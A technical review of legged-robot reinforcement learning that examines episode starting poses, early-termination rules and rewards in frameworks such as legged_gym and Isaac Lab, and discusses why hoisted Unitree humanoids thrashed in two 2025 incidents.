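| Joint angles | 0.5 to 1.5 times the default | 0.5 to 1.5 times the default | random |
| Joint speeds | up to 0.1 rad/s | zero | not listed |
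| Early termination | base contact above 1 N | trunk contact above 1 N | base below 0.2 m, or tilt above 0.8 rad (46°) |
| Pushes | up to 1 m/s | up to 1 m/s, every 15 s on average | up to 0.5 m/s, every 5 s |

Much of this randomness doesn't change the robot's posture. On flat ground, the robot has the same balance problem if it starts half a meter to the left or faces north instead of east. The joint angles and starting speeds affect its balance more.

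The A1's default front thigh angle is 0.8 radians, so scaling produces starting angles from 0.4 to 1.2 radians (23 to 69 degrees). Its knees start bent by 43 to 129 degrees. Because each joint gets its own random factor, one leg may start nearly straight while the others are folded, and the robot must immediately catch itself. This variety is useful, but the trunk always starts level above the four legs.

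Scaling also cannot move a joint whose default angle is zero. NVIDIA's *Tutorial 13* gives the default pose for H1, a larger Unitree humanoid. The hips bend by −0.28 radians, the knees by 0.79 and the ankles by −0.52. These angles add up to almost zero, which keeps the soles flat when the trunk is upright. Nine of the 19 joints, including the waist, have a default of zero. If a developer applied the 0.5-to-1.5 rule to this pose, those nine would start every episode at zero.

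In Rudin and colleagues' work, where a robot restarts depends on how far it walked in the previous episode. A robot that walks off the edge of its 8-meter square of terrain starts the next episode on a harder square, and one that covered less than half the commanded distance moves to an easier one. An early crash therefore usually leads to easier terrain. The training varies the stairs and slopes this way, but not which way up the robot starts.

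### The random-orientation reset in Isaac Lab

Isaac Lab, a newer framework that runs on NVIDIA's simulator, supplies a library of functions instead of a single standard setup. The developer of each task picks from them and sets the numbers. The reset function `reset_root_state_uniform`, documented in *isaaclab.envs.mdp*, takes a range for position and for each of the three rotations (roll, pitch and yaw). Any rotation without a range is set to zero, so the robot starts tilted only if the developer specifies it.

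Isaac Lab also contains `reset_root_state_with_random_orientation`, which draws the robot's orientation uniformly from all possible ones, so it can already start a robot on its back or side. Half of these starts put the trunk more than 90 degrees from upright. Unitree's G1 walking task uses Isaac Lab's functions but randomizes only the starting position and yaw. LeggedGym-Ex has settings for random roll and pitch, but both are zero by default.

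Switching to the random-orientation function would achieve little without a change to the ending rule. If the orientation is uniformly random, the share of starts with a tilt below an angle θ is

(1 − cos θ) / 2

About 15% of episodes would start within the G1 limit of 0.8 radians. The other 85% would violate the limit at the first check and end with almost no data. A rule based on base contact would let those episodes run a little longer, until the robot's trunk landed.

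The ending rules are just as adjustable. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations* includes functions for contact force, tilt, low base height and the time limit. None of the first three has a default threshold, so leaving one out of a task is as easy as including it. The tilt function computes

tilt = arccos(−g_z)

where g_z is the vertical component of gravity as measured in the robot's own frame. It is −1 for an upright robot, 0 for one on its side and 1 for one that is upside down.

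One function ends the episode when the robot's base is too low, but none ends it when the base is too high. A robot lifted upright off the floor would stay within the limits on contact, tilt and minimum height, but an ordinary scene has nothing to lift it.

The library's push function accepts a vertical speed, but a 1 m/s upward push raises a robot only 5 centimeters, and the robot is back down within about 0.2 seconds. Another function applies random forces to the body, but a steady upward force is a poor way to lift a robot because it is either less than the robot's weight or keeps accelerating the robot upward. To hold a robot at a certain height, the force has to change with height, like the force from the spring that Dong and colleagues added for their rope training.

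Rofunc's ANYmal code also has a setting that fixes the base in place, which would let the legs hang free if the base were high enough. But the code applies this setting when it loads the robot model that every simulated copy uses, so it cannot mix suspended episodes with ordinary walking. A fixed base also cannot swing or turn in response to the legs, as a robot on a rope does.

### How many samples show a fall

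A simple count shows how rarely a competent policy falls during training with these settings. The numbers are illustrative, not measured in a training run.

In a hypothetical set of 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, at 50 steps per second, the robot walks until the time-out in 99. In the other episode, it loses its balance at step 475 and its base touches the ground at step 500. With early termination, the episode ends there and the data contains 99,500 steps in total. The 25 steps of falling make up about 0.025% of them, and no step shows the robot lying down. If the episode continued and the robot could not get up, the data would include another 500 steps of it on the ground, or 0.5% of 100,000 steps.

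Early in training the proportions are very different. Suppose every robot loses its balance after 25 steps and lands after 50.

| | Upright | Falling | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training, with termination | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Early in training, without termination | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Later, with termination | 99.975% | 0.025% | 0% |
| Later, without termination | 99.475% | 0.025% | 0.5% |

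The rule saves 95 steps in 100 at the start of training, but one in 200 once the policy walks well. Most configurations still apply it unchanged throughout training. Because PPO discards old data, a policy near the end of its training learns almost entirely from batches like those in the third row. At this rate, one batch from Rudin and colleagues' main run would contain about 25 steps of falling.

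At the later rates, their whole run of 34 days of robot time would include about 12 minutes of falling. Without termination, it would also include around four hours of lying on the ground, which is a small share of the data but a lot of experience for robots that otherwise get none.

Real training runs move gradually between the two extremes. Rudin and colleagues saw simulation speed change by a factor of two between the first minutes and the end of training, partly because the robots crashed less and needed fewer resets, which are slow to compute. *G1 Running*, a developer's log from May 2026, records a similar early phase for a humanoid learning to run, in which episodes grew longer and rewards rose, but many episodes still ended because the robot reached the tilt limit.

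### What a fallen robot would earn

If a developer deleted only the crash rule, the policy would get data from fallen robots but might not learn anything useful from it, because none of the nine reward terms in Rudin and colleagues' table measures the tilt or height of the trunk. With the rule in place, the robot has to stay up mainly because it cannot collect reward after a crash.

Their main term rewards the robot for matching the commanded velocity:

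reward = exp(−e² / 0.25)

where e is the difference between the commanded and the actual horizontal velocity, in m/s. A robot lying still under a command to walk at 1 m/s earns about 0.02, against 1 for a perfect match. At a commanded 0.5 m/s it already earns 0.37. If the command is to stand still, lying motionless earns the full amount.

LeggedGym-Ex issues a zero command with a probability of 0.4 by default, so that robots learn to stand in place. MushroomRL sets only very slow commands to zero, which affects about 3% of all commands. Without the crash rule, a policy trained on many zero commands could score well by staying on the floor much of the time.

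Raising negative totals to zero causes another problem. On the floor, a robot that kicks violently may have a raw total of −5 and one that kicks gently −1, but both receive zero, so training doesn't favor the gentler movement. While the robot is walking, this clipping helps because it removes any incentive to end an episode early to escape penalties.

The reward in Unitree's G1 task would treat a fallen robot differently. *Parameter Tuning Guide* lists a weight of −5 for tilt and −10 for deviating from a standing height of 0.78 meters. If both penalties use the squared errors that *Case Study* describes for legged_gym, a G1 flat on its back with its pelvis 10 centimeters up would lose about 9.6 points, while the positive weights total 3.15. Unless the code clipped the total, getting up would greatly improve the score. But the episode ends when the robot tilts 46 degrees, so training never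 reaches that part of the reward.

The simulated body may also be too simplified to lie down realistically. To save computing time, Rudin and colleagues kept collision shapes only for ANYmal's feet, shanks, knees and base. Any other part would pass through the floor, so the robot could come to rest in a posture the real machine cannot take. Anyone who wants usable data on fallen robots has to check the reward and the collision model as well as the termination rule.

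### The recipe in later projects

Later code mostly still ends episodes early but changes the conditions for doing so. MotrixLab's *Unitree GO1 Locomotion*, a walking task for another small quadruped, ends an episode when the trunk touches the ground or the robot becomes unstable in some other way. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) keeps the 1-newton limit for contact on the torso and adds a limit on the base's acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times that of gravity, so a hard enough impact ends the episode even if the torso touches nothing.

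The G1 rule ends the episode earlier in a fall than a contact rule does. If the robot tips over at its feet without bending, its pelvis is still about 54 centimeters above the ground when the tilt reaches the 0.8-radian limit. The data therefore includes the loss of balance but not the rest of the fall or the landing. The guide suggests raising the limit to let the robot recover from larger tilts.

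In LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot.py*, a failure is either a contact force above 10 newtons on one of the listed body parts or too much tilt. The default tilt limit is about 84 degrees, so the robot can be almost on its side before the tilt counts as a failure. The code resets the robot only if the failure persists, by default for 0.1 seconds (five steps), so a trunk that briefly grazes a stair doesn't end the episode. Isaac Lab's contact function takes the largest force in the sensor's recent history, so a single short knock can be enough to end an episode.

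The tenth-of-a-second wait in LeggedGym-Ex adds very little data from robots lying on the ground. In the illustrative count above, it would add about five steps in 100,000, or 0.005%. The wait filters out false alarms, but it is far too short for a robot to get up. Yang and colleagues gave their tracker four seconds on average so that it could learn to recover. Anyone who wants recovery data could lengthen the wait.

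In the shared LeggedGym-Ex configuration, the list of body parts whose contact counts as a failure is empty by default, so each robot's own configuration has to name them. Leaving the list empty turns off the contact rule, but the tilt limit still applies.

*GeCCo* (2025) also ends an episode when the robot's body touches the ground or another surface, and gives safety as a reason. The rule pushes the policy to avoid such contact, which reduces the risk of damage during normal operation.

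## Two hoisted Unitree humanoids that thrashed in 2025

Engineers often hang a humanoid from a crane or frame while they test it, so it can't fall and break. The training scenes in legged_gym and Isaac Lab normally contain no such support. In 2025, two widely shared videos showed Unitree humanoids thrashing while attached to a hoist. No public training configuration or technical investigation is known for either robot, so the only available evidence about the cause is short clips, press reports and one team member's posts.

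### The H1 in a Chinese test facility

The first video spread in early May 2025. It shows an H1, which is 1.8 meters tall and weighs 47 kg, hanging from a crane with two men beside it. The robot suddenly flailed its arms and legs, knocked over equipment and forced the men back (Ngo, 2025, *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*). Neither man was injured. The H1's joints can produce up to 360 newton-meters of torque (New Atlas, *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?*), enough to hold up 73 kg at the end of a half-meter limb.

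The location and occasion of the test are uncertain. heise online's *Malfunction* places it in an unidentified Chinese factory, while New Atlas repeats a YouTube channel's claim that Unitree was about to demonstrate the robot at a public event.

Reporters also disagree about how the thrashing ended, which matters for working out its cause. According to heise online, the robot's movements had shifted the frame, and an engineer moved the frame back and switched the robot off. Boing Boing reports that a worker pulled the crane back and that the robot stopped moving once it hung in the air. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributes the stop to a complete power shutdown. These accounts may all describe the same few seconds, since the worker could have lifted the robot and cut its power at nearly the same time.

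### DeREK, the fighting robot

Cix Liv of REK, a robot combat company, posted the second video on July 19, 2025. Futurism's *I'm so sorry* describes a robot named DeREK flailing in its harness until the crane holding it collapsed. Liv asked viewers to make the clip go viral to help pay for repairs, and explained in a follow-up post that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". The robot could still walk afterwards.

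Reports differ on which model DeREK is. Futurism thinks it is a G1, Unitree's smaller humanoid. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, calls it an H1. So do Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* and another AI-written entry, OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025). Knutsson (2025), in *Viral rogue robot sparks new AI safety fears*, calls it an H1 in the text and a G1 in the caption of a picture from REK.

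The G1 is more likely. Knutsson also places the event in a Chinese factory, but Liv is based in San Francisco, which suggests that details of the May video got mixed into the later story.

Futurism couldn't tell whether the clip was a publicity stunt, and Ngo notes that nobody had independently verified it. Liv clearly wanted attention for it. But the explanation blames Liv's own team, and Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) also reports that Liv attributed the incident to human error.

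Unitree is not known to have publicly explained either event. New Atlas asked the company about the first video and Knutsson about the second, but neither had received an answer when their articles appeared.

### What a walking policy may experience on a hoist

Liv mentioned that the feet were off the ground but didn't explain how that would lead to thrashing. The explanation below is a hypothesis based on how walking policies generally work, and nobody has confirmed it for either robot.

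The explanation starts with the policy's inputs. For their G1 policy, Dong and colleagues list joint angles and speeds, the body's rotation rate, the direction of gravity, the policy's own last action and the operator's commands. None of these measures height, the pull of a rope or contact between the feet and the floor. All of them are still available when the robot is on a hoist, and a robot hanging upright and still has the same gravity direction and rotation rate as one standing still.

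Hoisting a robot first changes its joint angles. Suppose it takes 30 newton-meters to hold a bent knee under the robot's weight, and the stiffness k_p of the PD controller is 150 newton-meters per radian. The knee then settles 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, short of its target, so during training the policy learns to command a knee angle that much straighter than the one it needs. When the robot hangs, the load disappears and the same command straightens the knee by another 11 degrees. The policy then receives a combination of joint angle and last action that rarely occurs on the ground, and it may respond by bending the leg again.

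The robot's balance corrections then stop working. On the ground, a robot leaning five degrees forward can press its toes down to tip its body back, which soon reduces the lean. If the harness holds it in the air at the same angle, that command turns the foot but barely moves the trunk, so the next gravity reading still shows a lean of about five degrees.

A persistent lean doesn't by itself make the corrections grow. A policy without memory that received identical readings would simply repeat its command. Something in the input has to change, and one candidate is the last action. A much simplified policy could follow the rule

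a_t = k·e + c·a_(t−1)

where a_t is the command at step t, e is the lean, k is the strength of the reaction and c is the weight on the previous command. If e stays constant and c is below 1, the command climbs toward k·e/(1 − c). That is twice the first response for c = 0.5 and ten times for c = 0.9. If c is 1 or more, the command grows until it hits a limit.

On the ground, the lean shrinks after a few commands, so a policy with a large c can balance well without giving extreme commands. Control engineers call a similar problem windup, where a controller that adds up past errors pushes harder and harder against something that can't move. A real policy is far more complicated than this rule, and its equivalent of c may be small or negative.

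Windup alone would produce a strange, stiff pose. Thrashing requires commands that keep changing direction, and the missing ground could cause that too. With a foot planted, the leg motors have to move most of the robot's mass. In the air they move only the leg, so the same torque accelerates it much faster. By the time the next command arrives, typically a fiftieth of a second later, the leg may have overshot, and the policy may send it back just as hard.

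Leg movements can also set the whole body swinging. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a humanoid hanging from a robot arm learned to swing as high as it could within 20 seconds, using only the forward and backward motion of its hips, knees and ankles. A walking policy, which isn't trained to swing, would hit the right rhythm only by accident, but if it did, the swing would add to the tilt it was already trying to correct.

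The policy might instead settle into a fixed posture with its legs dangling. Some of DeREK's flailing may also have a simpler explanation. REK works on remote piloting, so the "full body policy" may have been a motion tracker, and the robot may have been copying a movement that would have looked normal on the ground.

### How well the evidence fits

The July event fits the hypothesis as far as Liv's post describes it, since the policy was running while the robot's feet were off the ground. Dynamic Business also describes a feedback loop in the balance system, but it appears to infer this from the same post. Without a recording of the sensor readings and commands, we can't distinguish a growing correction from a motion tracker working as designed while the robot hung in the air.

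The May event fits less well. If Boing Boing reported the sequence correctly, the H1 thrashed while its feet could still reach the floor and stopped when the crane lifted it clear. If lifting simply caused thrashing, we would expect the opposite. But the power cut alone may explain why the robot stopped, in which case the timing isn't evidence of what caused the thrashing.

Another explanation for the May video is that the robot, held by its head from a crane, registered the tether's pull as a fall and made ever larger corrections that the tether kept blocking. This may be right, but the sourcing is weak. New Atlas offers it only as a possibility and traces it to the YouTube channel. The Western Journal's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Humans After Terrifying Error* found much the same account on an Instagram page about AI news. Fox News presents it as the conclusion of engineers, experts and investigators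 but doesn't name any of them.

The tether account makes some physical sense, but a tether that holds a robot upright and motionless doesn't produce readings that look like a fall. It has to tilt the robot or keep it from moving as commanded. A crane standing off to one side could do both by holding the robot at a slant while its feet scraped the floor. Pulling the crane back would then let the robot hang straight. In the simplified rule above, e would drop to zero and, with c below 1, the commands would die away. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the tether account with Boing Boing's version of the ending.

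A programming mistake would also explain the May video. heise online calls a coding error probable, and Notebookcheck's *Robot goes berserk* reports the same suspicion but notes that nobody has officially confirmed a cause. If a program sent the leg commands to the wrong joints, for example, the robot would thrash on the ground as well as in the air, and wider training data wouldn't help. No report establishes that the H1 was running a learned policy.

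Later incidents show that humanoids can also move violently without a hoist. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), again an AI-written summary, mentions erratic thrashing in August 2026 but no suspension. The following month, Ζώταλη (2026), in *Κίνα*, reported that a Unitree humanoid in Shaoxing began a series of spinning kicks during a test and knocked an engineer's phone several meters away, also without mentioning a hoist. No other case of a suspended humanoid thrashing was known as of early December 2026, so the hypothesis rests on one event that fits it and one that fits only in part.

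An experiment could test the hypothesis better than another video could. The simulator that Unitree's developers use to check a finished policy has an elastic band that can hold the robot up. Anyone with a trained G1 walking policy could raise the robot on that band in small steps and record the size of the policy's commands. If the commands grew as the feet lost contact, that would support the hypothesis. Repeating the run with the last-action input fixed at zero would help show whether windup played a part, although that change also gives the policy an unfamiliar input.

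### What wider starts could supply, and what needs a rope

A hoisted robot is in an unfamiliar situation in several respects at once, and they don't all have the same remedy.

| What the robot may meet on a hoist | What would put it into the training data |
|---|---|
| A tilted trunk or unusual joint angles | Wider starting poses, and a tilt limit that allows them |
| Legs without load for a fraction of a second | Starts in mid-air, or jumping |
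| Legs without load for many seconds, with the body nearly still | A simulated rope or other support |
| A steady pull on the head while the feet touch the floor | An outside force at the head |

The default resets, which start the robot with a level trunk, can therefore explain part of the problem. A policy that had started some episodes tilted, with its joints in odd positions, might thrash less when a harness holds it that way. But the ground would still push back in all of those episodes, so the policy would learn that the right foot movements correct a lean, which isn't true on a hoist.

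Early termination probably explains less, since a scene without a rope has no hanging to cut off. But if the H1 tilted far over in its harness, a rule like the G1's tilt limit would have kept similar angles out of training.

The usual random pushes don't make up for this missing training data, because each push lasts only an instant, while a tether keeps pulling for as long as it is taut. A policy trained only on pushes learns to respond to disturbances that end on their own.

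### Starting the policy with the feet on the ground

Operators can avoid the problem at startup without retraining. *trackerLabDeploy unitree*, a deployment guide, gives the steps for a real G1. The motors apply no torque at first, which the operator can check by shaking the joints by hand. When the operator presses a button, the robot moves to its default joint position. The operator then slowly lowers the hoist until the feet touch the ground, and only then switches to motion control.

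The middle step is safe in the air because the policy isn't running yet. The joints hold a fixed pose, so tilting the trunk doesn't trigger a correction. By the time the policy takes over, the robot is in its default pose with its feet on the floor, much like a simulated robot at the start of an episode.

Unitree's instructions in *unitree rl lab* follow the same order for a simulated G1. The user makes the robot stand up, brings its feet to the ground, starts the policy and then removes the elastic band. The band stays on for the first moments of walking control so that a robot that fails immediately doesn't crash to the floor. The policy therefore runs briefly with a support that its training scene probably lacked, which seems acceptable as long as the feet carry enough of the weight.

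By its own account, Liv's team did the reverse. The rule is easy to forget, but software could enforce it by estimating the load on the legs from the motor torques and preventing the policy from starting until the legs bear weight. A robot that is already walking when someone lifts it is harder to protect, because running and jumping also take both feet off the ground. The software would have to wait a little before intervening, and a policy can send many commands in that time.

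### Policies trained off the ground

A neural network can learn to control a robot in the air if its training includes being airborne. In *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity*, Rudin, Kolvenbach and colleagues (2021) trained SpaceBok, a 22 kg quadruped, to turn itself in flight by moving its legs. The robot was meant for places such as asteroids, where a jump lasts for seconds. It has no spinning wheel or thruster to turn it, so the team gave it weighted feet of 330 grams each.

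Their first task involved no ground contact. Each episode started the robot in mid-air at a random pitch angle, and the policy had to bring it level. The range of starting angles widened from half a turn to a full turn during training.

A rule that ended the episode with a large penalty if two legs collided also caused trouble here. Before the team tuned the training, several policies stayed still when the starting angle was large, because the risk of the collision penalty outweighed the steady penalty for facing the wrong way. The team solved this with several changes, including narrower starting angles at first and much larger batches of data.

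In simulation, the finished policy turned the robot by 90 degrees in under 1.5 seconds, while hand-written leg movements took more than 3 seconds. The team then mounted the real SpaceBok on its side on a platform that floats on air above a very flat floor, so that gravity didn't affect the turn. The real robot turned in less than 2.5 seconds and recovered when someone pushed it by hand, although it had never been pushed in training. A second policy jumped back and forth between two walls dozens of times in a row, turning over on the way.

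The mount bent when the legs moved quickly, and the robot shook. In response, the team modeled the mount in simulation as a spring between the robot and its platform, and varied the attachment point by up to 10 centimeters. The same remedy applies to a hoist, although it is a different kind of support.

Turning about all three axes was harder, and the team showed it only in simulation. For about half of the training, the policy kept turning the robot the wrong way and at times scored worse than one that did nothing. Landing was easier to learn because the robot crashed when it turned the wrong way, which gave the policy a clear training signal. With an extra motor in each hip, the simulated robot could make any turn in under 3 seconds. These results make it unlikely that a walking policy would discover useful mid-air corrections by chance.

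Training also can't make up for a body that can't turn. *S-Cheetah* (2026) tested simulated quadrupeds that started a fall upside down. A robot with a flexible, motorized spine landed successfully in nearly 100% of trials in one simulator and 88% in another, while a version with a rigid trunk almost never did. In *Around the World* (2026), Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong built a 270-gram quadruped whose legs can rotate all the way around. A single policy lets it walk either way up and recover from landings.

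*SwingBot* (2026) is the clearest example of a humanoid hanging on purpose. In it, a real robot swings hand over hand along a row of bars. Trial and error alone rarely found the sequence of letting go, swinging and catching the next bar, so the training used a few key poses to bring the robot into those situations early on. As on a hoist, the policy on the real robot had no reliable reading of whether its hooks were touching a bar, but it still coped with disturbances, a payload and changes in bar spacing. Unlike a robot on a hoist, this one holds itself up, and moving its arms moves its body.

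The rope training by Dong and colleagues comes closest to the two incidents. They found that the simulated rope needed damping as well as a spring, because the robot oscillated noticeably more with a spring alone. They also varied when the pull stopped, so the policy was trained on sudden losses of support like those that occur when someone unhooks a robot.

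## Controlled tests of wider starting poses and delayed resets

Starting episodes from a wider range of poses could supply some of the experience that a policy lacks when its robot has fallen or been lifted. To find out the benefits and drawbacks, researchers have varied where episodes start, or when they end, while changing little else. Most of these tests used simple simulated bodies, which take little enough computation to train many times.

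### Four walkers with adjustable starting poses

Reda and colleagues tested starting poses on four walkers from the Bullet physics simulator. Ant has four legs. The other three move only in a vertical plane. HalfCheetah runs on a front leg and a back leg, Walker2D walks on two legs, and Hopper has one leg.

By default, every joint starts within 0.1 radians (6 degrees) of zero, so all episodes begin in nearly the same pose. Reda and colleagues instead drew each starting angle θ uniformly from the range

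κ θ_min ≤ θ ≤ κ θ_max

where θ_min and θ_max are the joint's limits. At κ = 1 a joint can start anywhere it can move to, and at κ = 0.3 the range is three tenths as wide. They use κ = 0 as the label for the default narrow starts.

The experiments used TD3, which, unlike PPO, stores past experience and keeps learning from it. Each setting was run ten times with different random seeds. Some policies were trained on the same range of starts used in the test, and others only on a narrow range. Scores are the average total reward per episode.

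| Walker | κ in the test | Trained on the same κ | Trained on narrow starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0 | 3,422 | same |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 2,808 | same |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |
| Hopper | 0 | 2,300 | same |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,623 | 1,287 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 1,358 | 761 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 995 | 397 |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 529 | 326 |
| Hopper | 1 | 529 | 326 |
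| Walker2D | 0 | 2,459 | same |
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| Walker2D | 0.6 | 1,497 | 131 |
| Walker2D | 0.7 | 1,256 | 61 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 585 | 9.8 |

Policies trained on a narrow range of starting poses do much worse when they start outside it. On Walker2D, their score dropped from 2,459 to 644 at κ = 0.3 and to 9.8 at κ = 1. The walker earns about 1 point for every step it stays up, so 9.8 probably means it fell almost at once. Policies trained on the same range of starts used in the test scored nearly four times as much at κ = 0.3 and sixty times as much at κ = 1.

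But the matched scores fall as κ grows, and most of the walkers also learn more slowly. Reda and colleagues attribute this to very different starts, which scatter the experience over unconnected regions of the state space and make it harder to learn how to act in any of them. For Walker2D, the matched score is 4% lower at κ = 0.3, 27% lower at κ = 0.5 and 76% lower at κ = 1.

Some of that decline may come from the test. The κ = 1 policies were also tested from κ = 1 starts, and any policy might fall from some of those poses. The table has no scores for policies trained from wider starting poses but tested from the default pose, so it doesn't show how much the wider training worsens ordinary walking.

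In a separate experiment, Reda and colleagues used wider starting poses to help Walker2D learn ordinary walking. When controlled through PD controllers, Walker2D tended to stand still and collect the survival bonus. They avoided this by training with κ = 0.3 for 180,000 steps and then switching to the default starting poses.

HalfCheetah is the exception, since narrow training did slightly better than wide training on it even at κ = 1. Ant's matched score fell by only 8%. Reda and colleagues attribute this to the natural stability of these two bodies, which soon settle into similar positions on the ground wherever their joints start.

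The ending rules may also have helped HalfCheetah. A fall ends the episode for Ant, Hopper and Walker2D, but HalfCheetah continues to the time limit, so even its narrow training can include awkward postures. Ant is also stable, but narrow training halved its score at κ = 1. This explanation is a guess, because Ant and HalfCheetah differ in many other ways.

The Hopper rows for κ = 0.5 and κ = 1 match to two decimal places in both columns. Averages of ten random runs would rarely match this closely, so one of the rows may be a copying error, and the Hopper trend is reliable only up to κ = 0.4.

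Reda and colleagues caution that their walkers are simple and that other algorithms may give different results. The experiment varies only joint angles and includes no rope or obstacle, so it doesn't measure how well a policy works when the walker is hanging or pinned.

### Why the starting states matter in theory

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out why a policy might need to train from states in which it will never start. They considered a learner that trains from a restart distribution μ, which the designer chooses, but has to perform well from another distribution, D. For a finite number of states, they proved that

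shortfall ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² × max_s [ d*(s) / μ(s) ]

The shortfall is how much less reward the trained policy earns from D than the best policy would. The term d*(s) is how often the best policy visits state s when it starts from D. Training stops when better actions could gain less than ε on average over the states that training visits.

The shortfall depends on the average gain still available in the states that the best policy visits, but training has made the average gain small only in the states visited during training. If the best policy visits a state ten times as often as training does, the remaining gain there can count ten times as much in the shortfall. To connect the two averages, Kakade and Langford use the fact that a state's weight in training is at least (1 − γ)μ(s), because some episodes start there.

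Suppose the best policy spends 2% of its time in a certain posture. If 1% of restarts begin in that posture, the ratio is 2, and if only 0.01% do, it is 200. If none do, the ratio is infinite and this form of the bound, like Agarwal and colleagues', gives no guarantee.

The bound is much too loose to predict scores, since 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. It still helps identify which states training has to cover, which depend on D. If a robot always starts on its feet and the best policy never falls, d* gives no weight to lying on the floor, and standing starts are enough. Once someone tips the robot over or hoists it, D has changed and the old guarantee no longer applies. Reda and colleagues similarly changed D for their narrowly trained policies when they raised κ in the test.

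Kakade and Langford also give a two-state example in which learning in one state reduces the data collected from the other. The policy at first spends 20% of its time in the second state. As it learns to stay in the first, that share falls as low as one in ten million, and progress stalls because the policy still has something to learn in the second state but almost never visits it. A walking policy may face the same problem, since the better it walks, the fewer falls it can learn from.

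They also warn that a network with limited capacity might do well on average over μ but still do badly from D, which is consistent with the drawback of training from a wide range of starts. They discuss mixing some of D into the restarts as one remedy, and also suggest using prior knowledge of which states a good policy visits.

*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) supports choosing the starts deliberately. In its test, a robot arm learned to put a rod into a hole from three groups of starts: reaching for the rod, holding it firmly, and having it almost in the hole. When training left out the almost-finished starts, success from the other two groups was 0%. Leaving out the reaching starts barely changed success from the remaining groups.

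More computing power can also offset some of the extra difficulty of varied starts. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used very varied starts for robot manipulation, and its policies succeeded from a much broader range of positions than policies trained with a method based on demonstrations. Training with few parallel simulations made progress only from starts close to the goal, and the full task needed a large number of simulations.

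### Restarting from the policy's own past

Tavakoli and colleagues built their restart distribution from states that the policy had visited during training. They stored these states and started new episodes from them, so that about 10% of all training steps came from such restarts. They trained with PPO and began every test from the usual starting states.

Picking stored states at random improved performance slightly on HalfCheetah and a great deal on a three-dimensional humanoid. Favoring states where the critic's prediction had been far off instead worked a little better on HalfCheetah and less well on the humanoid.

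For tasks with rare rewards, they restarted from the best past episodes. In one task, a simulated arm threw a ball and earned a reward only for hitting the goal area. With restarts, the arm learned to hit it in just under half of the attempts in all 42 runs. Without them, it learned nothing useful in 80% of the runs. The comparison included only runs in which the arm had hit the goal by luck early in training, which happened about one time in ten.

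So extra starting states can improve performance from the ordinary pose, which the κ table doesn't measure. One likely reason is that the policy had reached these states by itself, so they were relevant to the task. Random joint angles may produce a posture that no walker ever gets into.

The same property limits the method, because if every episode ends at a fall, the stored states include stumbles but no robots lying on the floor.

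### Removing early termination with and without wider starts

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues tested the effects of removing early termination and widening the starting poses on a simulated walker and hopper. One group of policies trained with early termination, a second without it but from the usual narrow range of starting poses, and a third from diverse poses, which for the walker included lying face down. The reward penalized any deviation from a target torso height, so the walker could earn more by getting up.

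In the test, a force pushed the robot for half a second, and the researchers measured how far it traveled. None of the policies had been trained with such pushes. The policies trained from diverse starts did best, and learned to get up and continue moving. Even a linear policy, which only multiplies the sensor readings by fixed weights and adds them up, could raise the walker from the floor, though its gait was less efficient. These results are all from simulation.

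In *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020), Babadi, van de Panne and colleagues show why removing early termination may not be enough. They switched it off and let simulated characters take random actions for ten seconds from an upright start. The characters fell almost immediately, and they were on the ground in most of the data.

They instead ran episodes of only half a second from random postures, rotations and speeds. Half of the episodes began in contact with the ground, 40% just above it and 10% higher up. The resulting data covered many more states, and controllers trained on it mostly did better than those trained on the data from upright starts. A short time limit can thus keep fallen states in the data without letting them dominate it.

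### A second attempt after a collision

Robots learning to navigate around obstacles usually train with a similar rule: any collision ends the episode, and the robot restarts somewhere else. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) questioned this rule. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal in a cluttered space, using laser measurements of the distance to obstacles.

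They delayed only the restart after a collision. Each collision still carried a 10-point penalty, and the critic still excluded any later reward, as if the episode had ended. But the robot kept collecting data from where it was, with the same goal and obstacles, until it had collided K times. DeepMimic's test, by contrast, had removed both the penalty and the restart.

With K = 2, the policy reached success rates of 50, 70 and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than with immediate restarts. After 50,000 training steps, it succeeded in 96% of test runs in the training environment and 80% in an unfamiliar one, compared with 93% and 74% for immediate restarts. These are averages over ten seeds, and any collision in a test run counted as a failure.

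Allowing more attempts (a larger K) reduced the benefit, and with K = 50 the policy did worse throughout training than with immediate restarts. A robot stuck against an obstacle keeps colliding in much the same way, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these near-identical collisions crowd out more useful data. When they discarded collisions in which the robot's heading had barely changed, the choice of K mattered much less.

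*SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined delayed restarts with restarts from past states to teach a quadruped to navigate. A collision had a 10% chance of ending the episode at first, rising to 50% as the robot got better at reaching its goals. When a collision did end the episode, the simulator usually put the robot back where it had been about two seconds before the collision, so it could try the same passage again. In the hardest simulated scenes, the robot succeeded in 90% of trials with this scheme and 83% without it.

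### Why falls may be different

A wheeled robot that bumps into a chair is still upright and can drive away at the next time step, while a fallen humanoid needs several seconds to get up, using movements that it never uses for walking. Wang and colleagues also ran their policy on a legged Unitree Go2, but the policy chooses only the forward and turning speeds, so it doesn't have to learn how to move the legs.

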